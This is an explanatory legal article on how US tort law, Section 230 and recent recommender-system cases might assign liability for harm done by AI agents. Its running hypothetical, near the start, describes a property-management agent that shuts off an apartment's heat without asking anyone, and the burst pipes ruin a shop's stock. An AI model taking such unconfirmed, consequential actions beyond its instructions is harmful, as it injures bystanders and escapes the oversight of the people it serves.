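# Assigning fault for AI agents: lessons from recommender-system and driver-assistance lawsuits

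## Who can be sued, and under which rules

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. When an agent's actions injure someone in the United States, the injured person's main remedy is a lawsuit under tort law, the rules that decide when one party must pay for harm it has caused another outside of any contract. Most tort law is state law, which judges developed over a couple of centuries in cases about such things as runaway carts, bad brakes and careless clerks. In the past decade courts have extended it to two earlier kinds of automated system: recommender systems, which choose and rank what each person sees on a social network or video site, and driver-assistance systems in cars. Those rulings are the closest available guide to how tort law might apply to agents.

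Suppose a landlord has an AI agent run an apartment building, answering tenants' messages, booking repairs and adjusting the heating. One January, the agent classifies an apartment as empty because the tenant has stopped replying, and shuts off the heat there. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins the stock of the shop downstairs.

The flood involves a chain of companies and people. The developer built the underlying model. The deployer, a property-software company, turned that model into a building manager and sells it to landlords. The user, here the landlord, set the task. The shopkeeper is a bystander, someone harmed without having bought or used the system. A company that sells its own agent directly to the public is both developer and deployer. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes much the same chain under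 other names. Model providers supply agent providers, whose customers, the "principals", delegate tasks such as booking a trip or finding deals within a budget. The agent itself cannot be sued, because it owns nothing and American law does not treat software as a person.

Nobody is watching when the landlord's agent turns off a radiator, and there is no fixed list of what it might do next. A feed that ranks videos only chooses what to show, so any harm usually passes first through the choices of the people who make the videos and the people who watch them. A car with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout, does act on the world directly, but it has one narrow task and a driver whose job is to stop it. The agent therefore fits rather badly with both the usual defence in feed cases, that someone else made the content, and the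 usual defence in car cases, that the driver should have been paying attention.

### Careless conduct and defective products

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person suing, must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a loss. A clear example is a software company that sells Minnesota landlords a heating feature it never tested in freezing weather.

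The best-known test for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If one unconfirmed shutoff in 10,000 ruins $100,000 of stock, the expected loss is $10 per shutoff, and a text message asking the landlord to confirm costs far less than that. Nobody knows P this precisely for a new technology, and juries seldom see the formula, but it still describes how lawyers argue about precautions.

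Users can also be liable for negligence. Gabison and Xian point to two forms familiar from employment. Negligent selection means choosing a helper without checking that it suits the job, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor it afterwards. A landlord who never opened the agent's activity log could face a claim of negligent supervision.

Under strict product liability, a maker can be held liable for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless. In the classic Nevada case, decided in 1966, the state's supreme court upheld a $2,500 award to Leo Dolinski, who had drunk from a bottle of Squirt and found a decomposing mouse inside. The bottler would have been liable even if it had proved that it took all reasonable care, but Dolinski still had to show that the bottle was defective, that the defect was there when the bottle left the bottler, and that it caused his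 injury.

Lawyers sort defects into three kinds. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners, set out this scheme in 1998 in its influential summary of the law, the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its intended design, as with Dolinski's bottle. Copies of software rarely differ from one another, so this kind matters least for AI. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design, so every unit has it. For example, the building manager always treats a silent tenant as absent. Failure to warn means that the maker does not tell users adequately about a danger, as when the sales material never mentions that the agent can cut off the heat without asking.

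Most disputes are over design, because courts disagree about how to tell a defective design from a sound one that still led to harm. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user with ordinary knowledge would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the maker could have reduced the foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design (a feasible, safer one) and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

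The Nevada Supreme Court had to choose between the consumer-expectation and risk-utility tests in *Ford v. Trejo* (2017), reprinted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*. Rafael Trejo died when a Ford Excursion rolled over and its roof was crushed. Ford had never run a physical roof-crush test on the model. Trejo's widow offered evidence that a stronger roof would have added $70 to the production cost and 70 pounds to the vehicle. Ford disputed that the design was feasible and argued that her husband's neck broke in the first roll, before the crushing mattered. The jury was instructed only on the consumer-expectation test and awarded $4.5 million. The majority rejected Ford's request for the risk-utility test, partly because it would require plaintiffs to prove a better design even where the maker controls all the information about the product, and partly because it would bring the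 maker's conduct, and so negligence, back into strict liability. Justice Pickering dissented, writing that both sides had presented evidence about alternative roofs but the jurors got no guidance on how to use it.

Her complaint has some force. Dividing the award by the price of the reinforcement shows that the stronger roof was worth its cost if it would have prevented one such death in about 64,000 vehicles, but the jury never had to do that calculation. Still, the majority's worry about who holds the information seems more important for AI, because developers hold the evidence on what safer designs were available.

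California addresses that worry differently. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), lets a plaintiff win on either test. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the product is not defective. The consumer-expectation test applies only where ordinary people's everyday experience lets them form minimum expectations about safety. A complex product can still meet that condition, since a landlord who knows nothing about neural networks can expect a heating manager not to freeze the pipes. The instruction's notes also quote a ruling that a product's users include anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable, which covers the shopkeeper.

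Liability is very strict for manufacturing defects. For design defects, the same notes quote a California appeals court saying that negligence and strict liability are the same in practice. That may overstate it, since the two can still differ in who has to prove what.

Product liability applies only to products. People hurt by a service usually have to prove negligence, and software has features of both products and services. Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous, which would favour negligence. They also present the opposing argument that the provider can prevent accidents more cheaply than users, who often cannot detect or fix defects.

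### Cause, helpers and shared fault

A defendant pays only for harm it proximately caused, meaning that the cause was close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility. The shutoff is a proximate cause of the ruined stock, but probably not of a heart attack that the shopkeeper's insurer suffers on reading the claim. One harm can have several proximate causes, so the plumber who left the pipe without insulation may also be liable. Juries usually decide whether a cause was proximate, as the Trejo jury did about the roof. In California product cases, the test is whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

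Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf, such as an employee. A bakery is liable when its van driver hits a cyclist on the delivery round, however carefully it chose the driver. It generally would not be liable for an independent courier who set the routes and hours. Courts distinguish the two situations by looking at the contract and how much control the hiring party exercised. The rule doesn't transfer directly to software because a legal agency relationship needs the agreement of both sides, as Gabison and Xian note, and a language model cannot agree in the required sense.

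Aiding and abetting is harder to prove, because it requires knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing. A software company is liable on this ground if it learns that a landlord is freezing tenants out on purpose and then helps set up the agent to do it, but not if it merely sold the same program to a thousand landlords, one of whom used it for that purpose.

When several parties are at fault, the jury divides the damages by percentage. This rule, called comparative fault, also counts the plaintiff's own carelessness, so a shopkeeper who left stock on the basement floor after an earlier leak recovers less. Some states award nothing to a plaintiff who bears half or more of the blame. Comparative fault also applies in strict liability cases. In California, the maker is not liable if an unforeseeable misuse was the sole cause of an injury, but if misuse was only one factor,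 the jury accounts for it in the percentages.

How much the plaintiff can collect from each defendant depends on the state. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can make any one defendant pay everything the defendants owe together, and that defendant must then try to recover the others' shares. The two rules give the same result if every defendant can pay. Suppose the flood did $100,000 of damage and the software company has gone bankrupt. The table shows who bears the loss if, under joint and several liability, the shopkeeper collects $90,000 from the developer, which then recovers the landlord's $20,000.

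| Party | Share of fault | Bears under several liability | Bears under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 10% | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Landlord | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Software company (bankrupt) | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Developer | 40% | $40,000 | $70,000 |

If one defendant can't pay its $30,000 share of the damages, the victim bears that loss under several liability but can collect it from a richer defendant under joint and several liability. The difference matters in the AI industry, where small companies build products on the models of very large ones. Many states mix the rules. Some keep joint and several liability only for medical bills and other economic losses, and others only for defendants above a certain percentage of fault.

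### Section 230

Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, can defeat many of these claims regardless of what the defendant did, because it protects online services from liability for what other people post. Congress was reacting to court decisions that held services liable for offensive posts they had missed if they had removed others, which made it safer not to moderate at all. Subsection (c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by ...". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information.

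Most courts apply Section 230 as a three-part test, according to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*. The defendant has a defence if (1) it provides or uses an interactive computer service, (2) the plaintiff's claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and (3) the information came from someone else.

The first part is rarely in dispute. On the second, judges ask what the defendant would have had to do to avoid liability, whatever the claim is called. If the answer is to review, edit or remove other people's posts, the claim fails. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), for example, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, rejected claims that the plaintiffs had framed as product design. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company's ranking algorithm can turn other people's posts into the company's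 own speech.

Section 230 can bar some claims in a lawsuit but not others. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026), decided on November 3, a woman sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram. Her claim that Meta should have verified users' identities and ages failed because the judges saw such checks as part of Meta's role as a publisher. Her claim that Meta should have warned users about traffickers in general also failed. But Section 230 did not bar her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, because Meta could improve its reporting tool without having to monitor anyone's posts. That claim could still fail, since the trial judge must now decide whether California law recognises it.

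The statute probably would not help the companies behind the flooded shop, because turning off a radiator is not publishing and no third party made the decision.

### What each ruling decides

Some rulings in a lawsuit are much stronger evidence than others of what the law is or what happened. The first is usually on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no case even if the complaint is true. The judge assumes the plausible allegations are true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy for them. When a newspaper reports that a judge has "allowed a suit to proceed" at this stage, nobody has proved anything yet. A dismissal at this stage doesn't establish the facts either. The judges in *Doe 1 v. Meta* recounted the allegation that Facebook had boosted hateful posts in Myanmar, and held that Section 230 barred the claims anyway.

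If the case goes ahead, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses under oath. This stage, called discovery, tends to reveal a company's internal emails and test results. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if the evidence leaves no factual dispute that needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. A refusal means a reasonable jury could decide for either side.

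The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. Many end in settlements with secret terms, which don't decide questions of law. The cases that reach a jury are therefore a small, unrepresentative sample.

A civil jury decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. It usually decides who is responsible first, and then how much they owe. Compensatory damages cover the loss, and in some cases a jury may add punitive damages to punish and deter. The trial judge can reduce an award or set a verdict aside. Other companies can learn a lot from a verdict about how jurors view certain facts, but it does not bind other juries.

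Appeals judges check whether the trial court applied the law correctly, without hearing witnesses or taking new evidence, and they may send the case back. Their published rulings bind the lower federal courts in the same circuit, one of twelve regions. The law can therefore differ between California and Pennsylvania until the Supreme Court settles the question, and it hears fewer than 100 cases a year. Some appeals rulings, such as *Doe v. Facebook*, carry less weight because they are marked as not precedent, although that decision is still a fair sign of how the judges read their own earlier cases.

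The losing side normally has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Meta tried to appeal sooner, after a trial judge refused to dismiss claims in litigation that combines thousands of suits over harm to young users of social media. It argued that Section 230 gives a company a right not to face trial at all. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (August 10, 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the statute provides only a defence to liability, which an appeal after the verdict protects well enough. The Tenth Circuit had said the same in 2016.

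Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services big and small will now find it harder to get such suits dismissed early. This is true of only some suits. A judge who thinks that Section 230 applies can still end a case at the outset, and a trial judge who is unsure can permit an early appeal, though Meta sought that permission at one point in the same litigation and did not receive it. The ruling hurts a service whose judge wrongly refuses to dismiss the case. Meta can afford to fight on to a verdict and then appeal, while a small forum may have to settle a suit that it would have won.

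## Gonzalez v. Google and Twitter v. Taamneh: recommending terrorist videos

In November 2015, gunmen from the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American citizen, at a restaurant in Paris. In 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS and killed 39 people, including Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian. Gonzalez's family sued Google, which owns YouTube, and Alassaf's family sued Google, Facebook and Twitter in the case that became Twitter v. Taamneh. Both families sued in California under the Anti-Terrorism Act, a federal law that lets U.S. nationals claim damages for injuries from international terrorism. Because a judgment against ISIS would have been hard to collect, they relied on a 2016 amendment that extends liability to anyone who aids and abets such an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

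Neither case depended on a claim that the companies wanted anyone to die. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Twitter's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the Alassaf family's complaint conceded that the companies did not intend to aid terrorism.

The Gonzalez family said that YouTube's software recommended ISIS videos to users, which helped the group spread its message. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the family accepted that Section 230 protected Google for leaving the videos up, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *At the Supreme Court, the makings of a historic term*. But they argued that the recommendations were YouTube's own communications, so a claim about them would not treat Google as the speaker of somebody else's video.

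The trial judge dismissed the suit, calling the recommendation feature one of Google's "neutral tools". The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2021, holding that using "content-neutral algorithms, without more," does not make a website liable for what other people post (quoted in Brookings' *The Supreme Court and social media platform liability*, 2022). It followed its 2019 ruling in Dyroff v. Ultimate Software. The website in that case had emailed a user links to a new reply to a question about where to buy heroin in Jacksonville. Two of the three judges in the Google case thought that Section 230 should not protect recommendations, but one of them voted for Google only because Dyroff was binding.

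The Ninth Circuit found that Section 230 did not bar one of the family's claims, that YouTube had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, because paying someone is different from publishing their content. The claim failed on other grounds, and the family did not ask the Supreme Court to revive it (Fisher, 2023, *Gonzalez v. Google*).

The same Ninth Circuit opinion let the Alassaf family's suit go ahead. The trial judge had dismissed it without reaching Section 230, so the panel considered only whether the family had adequately alleged aiding and abetting, and it ruled that they had.

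### "Neutral tools" before the justices

The Supreme Court heard Gonzalez on February 21, 2023, and Taamneh the next day. Eric Schnapper argued for the families in both cases. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) republished the official record of the first argument. Justice Clarence Thomas began by asking whether YouTube used a special algorithm for ISIS videos, and Schnapper replied that it used the same algorithm for all videos. Thomas then described a viewer who likes pilaf from Uzbekistan and gets suggestions for more of it, and asked what was different about a viewer who likes ISIS videos.

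Schnapper answered that neutrality did not matter because Section 230 does not mention it. He said the statute would apply in the same way if clerks with file cards had matched the videos to the viewers. That seems right as a reading of Section 230, but it did not show that Google had knowingly helped ISIS in particular. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked him how he got "from a neutral algorithm to an aiding and abetting", and he put off most of the answer until the next day's argument.

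Justice Neil Gorsuch had other objections to the neutral-tools test. He told Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, that the phrase appears nowhere in the statute, that algorithms can generate content just as people can, and that he was not sure any algorithm is neutral, since most exist to maximise profits. He had earlier told Schnapper that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today". He suggested that Section 230 does not cover this because it goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting other people's content, the functions he read the statute as protecting.

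ChatGPT was then less than three months old. Gorsuch was asking counsel to assume the point so he could ask a further question, and the Court never ruled on it. Still, the point seems hard to rebut. Section 230 covers only information from someone else, and a company whose model composed the words can't attribute them to anyone else, except perhaps the user who typed the prompt.

Justice Elena Kagan asked about an algorithm designed to push ISIS videos at people who had shown no interest in them, and Blatt said that Section 230 would still apply unless the company was colluding with ISIS. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that a statute meant to encourage services to remove offensive material would then protect a service that promoted it. Blatt warned that if Google lost, people would bring product liability and negligence claims over design choices, including claims that a feed had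 made a child addicted. Juries were hearing such claims by 2026.

Kagan wondered why the technology industry should escape costs that every other industry has to bear, but she doubted that the justices, who she said were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet", should be the ones to change the rule.

The Court did not have to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. On May 18, 2023, it ruled against the Alassaf family in Taamneh and resolved Gonzalez in a short unsigned opinion. In a passage quoted by the law firm Proskauer, the Court wrote that most or all of the Gonzalez complaint seemed to fail under Taamneh, and it declined to apply Section 230 to a complaint with "little, if any, plausible claim for relief". If the Gonzalez family had no claim, it did not matter whether Google had a defence. The justices vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back.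 Dyroff was not before them, so its rule on content-neutral algorithms remained in force in the Ninth Circuit. Appeals courts have since disagreed over whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

### What counts as knowing and substantial help

Congress did not define aiding and abetting in the 2016 amendment. It pointed courts to Halberstam v. Welch, a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court held a burglar's live-in partner liable for a murder that he committed during a break-in. She had not been there, but for years she had kept the books for his burglary business. The Supreme Court's official summary, on Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), sets out the three elements that the Halberstam court required:

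1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself.

The Halberstam court used six factors to judge whether help was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. The Ninth Circuit had treated these more or less as a checklist. The Supreme Court thought this missed their purpose, which is to identify people who consciously and culpably took part in someone else's wrong. Without that limit, a letter carrier who delivered a criminal's mail could be an accomplice.

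The justices therefore weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff who can show less of one must show more of the other. Someone who holds a ladder for two minutes, knowing that the man climbing it is a burglar, is an accomplice despite giving little help. A hardware store that sold him the ladder without knowing his plans is not an accomplice, though it perhaps gave more help.

They also required more than support for ISIS as an organisation, since the claim was for injuries from a particular attack. But the link to the attack need not be strict. An accomplice can be liable without knowing every detail of the plan, and can also be liable for other foreseeable wrongs that follow from the one he meant to help. Someone whose role in a criminal enterprise is systemic and intentional enough can be liable for everything the enterprise does, as the burglar's bookkeeper was.

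The Alassaf family met the first two elements, since ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. The claim failed on the third element. The family alleged that the companies had helped ISIS by letting it use the platforms, by using algorithms that matched its posts with the people most likely to want them, and by removing too few of its posts despite knowing about them. Nobody alleged that Masharipov or ISIS had planned the Reina attack on the platforms, or that ISIS had received special treatment. The Court considered letting the public open accounts no more blameworthy than inventing email or the cell phone.

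The Court's view of the algorithms followed from that comparison. The software matched any content with any user who was likely to view it, so it treated ISIS the same way as a cooking channel. The Court regarded this matching as part of the infrastructure that handled all content on the platforms, and concluded that it did not turn passive assistance into "active abetting" (quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*). The remaining claim was that the companies had failed to keep ISIS off their platforms. Liability for a failure to act requires a strong showing of both knowledge and assistance, and the family had shown neither a link between the platforms and the attack nor a legal duty to cut off customers who misuse a service. The justices added that, on the family's theory, the companies would have aided every ISIS attack worldwide.

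The revenue-sharing allegation, made only against Google, came closer to active help, but it failed because the complaint did not state the amount of money, the number of accounts or the content of the videos.

The comparison with a telephone is the weak spot in this reasoning, because a telephone never suggests whom to call next. Malcolm Stewart, arguing for the federal government in Gonzalez, had described a platform that identifies people receptive to ISIS and sends them more and more extreme videos. A system could do that while applying the same formula to everyone. The Court did not examine whether YouTube's did, because the case was at the motion-to-dismiss stage and the parties had presented the algorithms as "agnostic" about content. Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* reported that Jackson wrote separately to say she understood both decisions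 to be narrow. The companies' success in looking passive also had a drawback. An article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, observed that the description fits the argument of states that want to regulate platforms as common carriers, like telephone companies.

### Gun makers and an internet provider

The Court has since applied the same approach outside terrorism, in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico, decided on June 5, 2025. The Mexican government had sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers bought from American dealers and took across the border. A federal statute blocks most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, but Mexico tried to use an exception by claiming that the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

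Mexico lost its suit against Smith & Wesson 9–0. Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not "an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales that the gun makers assisted. The makers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and failing to police the dealers was the same kind of inaction the Court had excused in Taamneh. Mexico also argued that the makers designed guns to appeal to the cartels, but many law-abiding customers bought the same models. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stressed that a better-supported complaint could still succeed.

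Cox v. Sony was a harder test because the provider had received warnings. More than 50 record labels sued Cox, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, in 2018. They said it had ignored over 163,000 notices about subscribers illegally downloading music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. They also had evidence that the manager in charge of piracy complaints had told his team to "F the DMCA", the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That 1998 law gives internet providers a defence to copyright claims if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. In 2019 a jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court upheld part of the verdict in 2024 and ordered a new trial on damages, which Cox said could have cost it $1.5 billion.

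The Supreme Court heard the case on December 1, 2025, and reversed on March 25, 2026, again without dissent. Thomas, who had written Taamneh, wrote for seven justices. He held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, but Cox had done neither.

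This is a stricter test than the one in Taamneh, because a great deal of knowledge can no longer make up for a modest amount of help. Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the new rule. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* explains that she relied on Taamneh and Smith & Wesson and would have kept the common law of aiding and abetting. She also worried that if a provider is safe from liability however many notices it ignores, it has little reason to disconnect anyone to earn the 1998 act's defence.

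The three rulings are strong evidence that the provider of a general service is hard to hold liable for a stranger's crime. The defendants ran social networks, made guns and supplied internet access, and no justice would have held any of them liable. Cox is the strongest evidence of the three because the labels lost after discovery and a trial, on facts about as damaging to the defendant as plaintiffs could hope to find.

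But all three plaintiffs were trying to make a company share the blame for someone else's deliberate wrong. The rulings have much less bearing on a company's liability for its own carelessness.

### A provider that has been warned

The counter-argument starts from how Taamneh weighs knowledge against assistance. The companies there knew in general that ISIS supporters were among their billions of users. *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, likewise describes the holding as one about generalised knowledge of misuse on a service open to everyone. A provider that keeps serving a named customer after learning that the customer is committing a particular kind of crime knows far more, so less help should be enough to make it liable. Schnapper made a similar point at the end of the Gonzalez argument, when he said that calling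 an algorithm neutral "loses its force once the defendant knows it's happening".

The Taamneh opinion cites Direct Sales v. United States (1943) as an example of how a routine supplier can become an accomplice. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that kept filling a small-town doctor's enormous orders for morphine after federal officials had warned it that doctors were misusing its service. The company sold a legal product at its ordinary prices. It was convicted because of the size of the orders together with the warning.

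Cox supports the opposite conclusion. Each notice in that case concerned a particular subscriber's connection, so the labels' evidence came much closer to showing specific knowledge than the Alassaf family's did, yet all nine justices sided with Cox. In copyright cases, a warning alone is now plainly not enough for liability. It is unsettled whether lower courts will apply the intent rule to ordinary tort law, because Thomas was interpreting copyright precedents, and state courts, which have the last word on most tort law, are free to keep the older balance. A warned provider probably faces a real risk of aiding-and-abetting liability only if it keeps giving the wrongdoer help that is unusual in kind or amount, as the drug company did.

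Negligence is probably the greater risk for a provider that ignores a warning, because the plaintiff does not have to show that the company took part in the crime. In Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue (1970), the federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable to a tenant whom an intruder had attacked in a hallway. The landlord knew of earlier assaults in the building and had let its security lapse, but no one suggested that the landlord had helped the intruder.

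The plaintiff in such a case still has to establish a duty. The Alassaf family could not name a duty to cut off dangerous customers, and the justices added that even breaching such a duty would not have made the companies accomplices to the attack. A landlord has a close relationship with his tenants, but an online service may have none with the person its customer injures. Section 230 also usually blocks the claim when the only remedy is to take down a post, no matter how many warnings the service received. In its November 2026 Doe v. Facebook ruling, the Ninth Circuit let a complaint about Instagram's reporting tool past Section 230. That complaint was about how a provider comes to be warned.

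## Anderson v. TikTok and Doe v. Meta: does Section 230 protect recommendations?

The Second Circuit in New York and the Ninth Circuit in the West had already held that Section 230 covers recommendations when the Supreme Court sent Gonzalez back without ruling on the question. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in Anderson v. TikTok that a company's recommendations can be its own speech, which the statute does not protect. The Ninth Circuit followed its earlier rule in Doe 1 v. Meta in April 2026, but all three judges on the panel wrote or joined opinions saying that their court had read Section 230 too broadly.

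### A ten-year-old's feed

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You Page", the feed the app opens to, showed her videos of the "Blackout Challenge", a dare in which people record themselves choking. She died trying it, and her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, for negligence and for designing a defective product. The trial judge dismissed the suit in 2022 because he thought it treated TikTok as the publisher of other people's videos.

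The Third Circuit relied on Moody v. NetChoice, which the Supreme Court had decided eight weeks earlier, when it revived the suit. Moody concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade group, argued that the laws interfered with the platforms' own speech, which the First Amendment protects. Justice Kagan compared a feed with a newspaper, whose editors express something by choosing which articles to print. When platforms apply their own standards to decide what a feed will show and in what order, she wrote, "they are making expressive choices". The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis of what the laws covered.

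Judge Patty Shwartz, writing for the majority in Anderson, applied this to Section 230, which protects a service only from claims over information that someone else provided. She reasoned that if arranging a feed is a platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also its own expression under Section 230. TikTok had used Nylah's demographics, her behaviour in the app and other data to compile her feed, and her mother was suing over TikTok's choice to put those videos in it, so it didn't matter that strangers had made them.

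Shwartz limited the ruling to recommendations the user had not asked for. If Nylah had found the videos by searching, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's material, and Shwartz left open whether Section 230 would protect it in that case.

Judge Paul Matey agreed that most of the suit should go ahead, but he relied on the older law of defamation instead of Moody. A newspaper that prints a false accusation is liable much as the writer is, whereas a newsstand that sells the paper is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it contained. Matey argued that Congress used "publisher" in Section 230 in 1996 to mean the newspaper's role, and so left distributors, like the newsstand, liable for what they knowingly pass on. On this reading, Section 230 would protect TikTok from a claim that the videos were merely present on its service, but not from a claim that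 it went on hosting or recommending them after learning that children were dying.

Matey's rule is harder on plaintiffs than the majority's in that they must prove what the company knew, but it covers hosting as well as recommending. The Fourth Circuit rejected such a rule in 1997, in Zeran v. America Online, reasoning that a service facing liability after every complaint would remove whatever anyone complained about. That objection still seems strong for defamation, where a service can't easily tell who is lying, but it is weaker for a video of a dare that has killed several children.

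TikTok asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. Nine industry groups supported the request in CCIA's *Brief of Computer & Communications Industry Association, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress* (2024), including NetChoice, whose argument in Moody the panel had used against TikTok. Six non-profits with differing politics, including Public Knowledge, the Reason Foundation and the Wikimedia Foundation, also supported it in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2024). The court refused, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Reconsider Decision Narrowing TikTok's Section 230 Protections*, so the panel's ruling stands. The ruling removed TikTok's Section 230 defence at the outset, but Anderson's mother would still have to prove that the feed was defective or that TikTok had been careless.

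### The Rohingya plaintiffs

The plaintiffs in Doe 1 v. Meta are two Rohingya women, members of a largely Muslim minority in western Myanmar, who lost their homes when soldiers and civilians attacked their villages. They sued Meta for negligence and strict product liability on behalf of a class of Rohingya, seeking at least $150 billion.

Their case was about how Facebook ranked posts. Facebook reached Myanmar in 2011, and Meta arranged for phone companies to install it on the handsets they sold. The ranking system, which dated from 2009, favoured posts that drew reactions, and the plaintiffs alleged that hateful posts drew the most. Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for the Ninth Circuit, illustrated the theory with a user who posts a fish curry recipe and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. Angry readers share the story and argue about it, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the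 user learns to post more such stories and fewer recipes.

The plaintiffs alleged that this design was defective because likes, shares and comments rewarded people for extreme posts, the algorithm amplified those posts, and users could not report them in Burmese.

The plaintiffs had a promising argument about the reporting tool but forfeited it by barely raising it on appeal. Six months later, the woman who sued over trafficking on Instagram used the same argument to overcome Section 230.

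The other two alleged defects failed two parts of the court's test. The plaintiffs were treating Meta as a publisher because, under the circuit's precedents, "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even if the user never asked for the content. They compared their claim with an earlier one that had survived Section 230, against Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed. Nelson replied that the filter itself created the danger in that case, while the danger here came from what other people had written.

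The information also came from someone else. The panel asked whether Meta had made a "material contribution" to what made the posts unlawful. Facebook had given users something close to a blank text box and ranked posts about the Rohingya by the same formula as everything else. The likes and comments that encouraged the people posting came from other users. The plaintiffs cited Moody to argue that the ranking was Meta's own message, but Dyroff, the 2019 case about the heroin emails, had already treated recommendations as a way of delivering other people's content.

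The plaintiffs also argued that Myanmar's law should apply because it has no equivalent of Section 230. Their expert found no Myanmar case about a social media company, and the panel concluded that the country's statutes did not address the question.

### What Berzon and Nelson would do instead

Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, agreed that precedent required this result but urged the full court to change that precedent. She would confine "publisher" to the traditional work of publication, which she described as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter something. She considered recommending posts, or introducing users to each other, closer to the work of "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter". She also accepted Anderson's reasoning and thought a recommendation carries a message from the company whether an algorithm or a person makes it.

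Nelson wrote a separate opinion to criticise the rule he had just applied. Like Matey, he would restore the old line between publishers and distributors. He also doubted that a duty to design a product safely is a publisher's duty. After Moody, he saw no clear reason for Section 230 to cover a claim against a personalised recommendation algorithm. But he thought the 2009 system made a poor test case because, as he understood it, it ranked posts by overall popularity and did not learn individual users' tastes. Berzon replied that the complaint alleged some personalisation and that the distinction should not matter.

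Nelson also suspected that the Rohingya plaintiffs would lose under ordinary product liability law, which traditionally covers tangible goods, because Facebook is not one. If he is right, a narrower Section 230 would lead to more discovery and more argument over state law, but not necessarily many more wins for plaintiffs.

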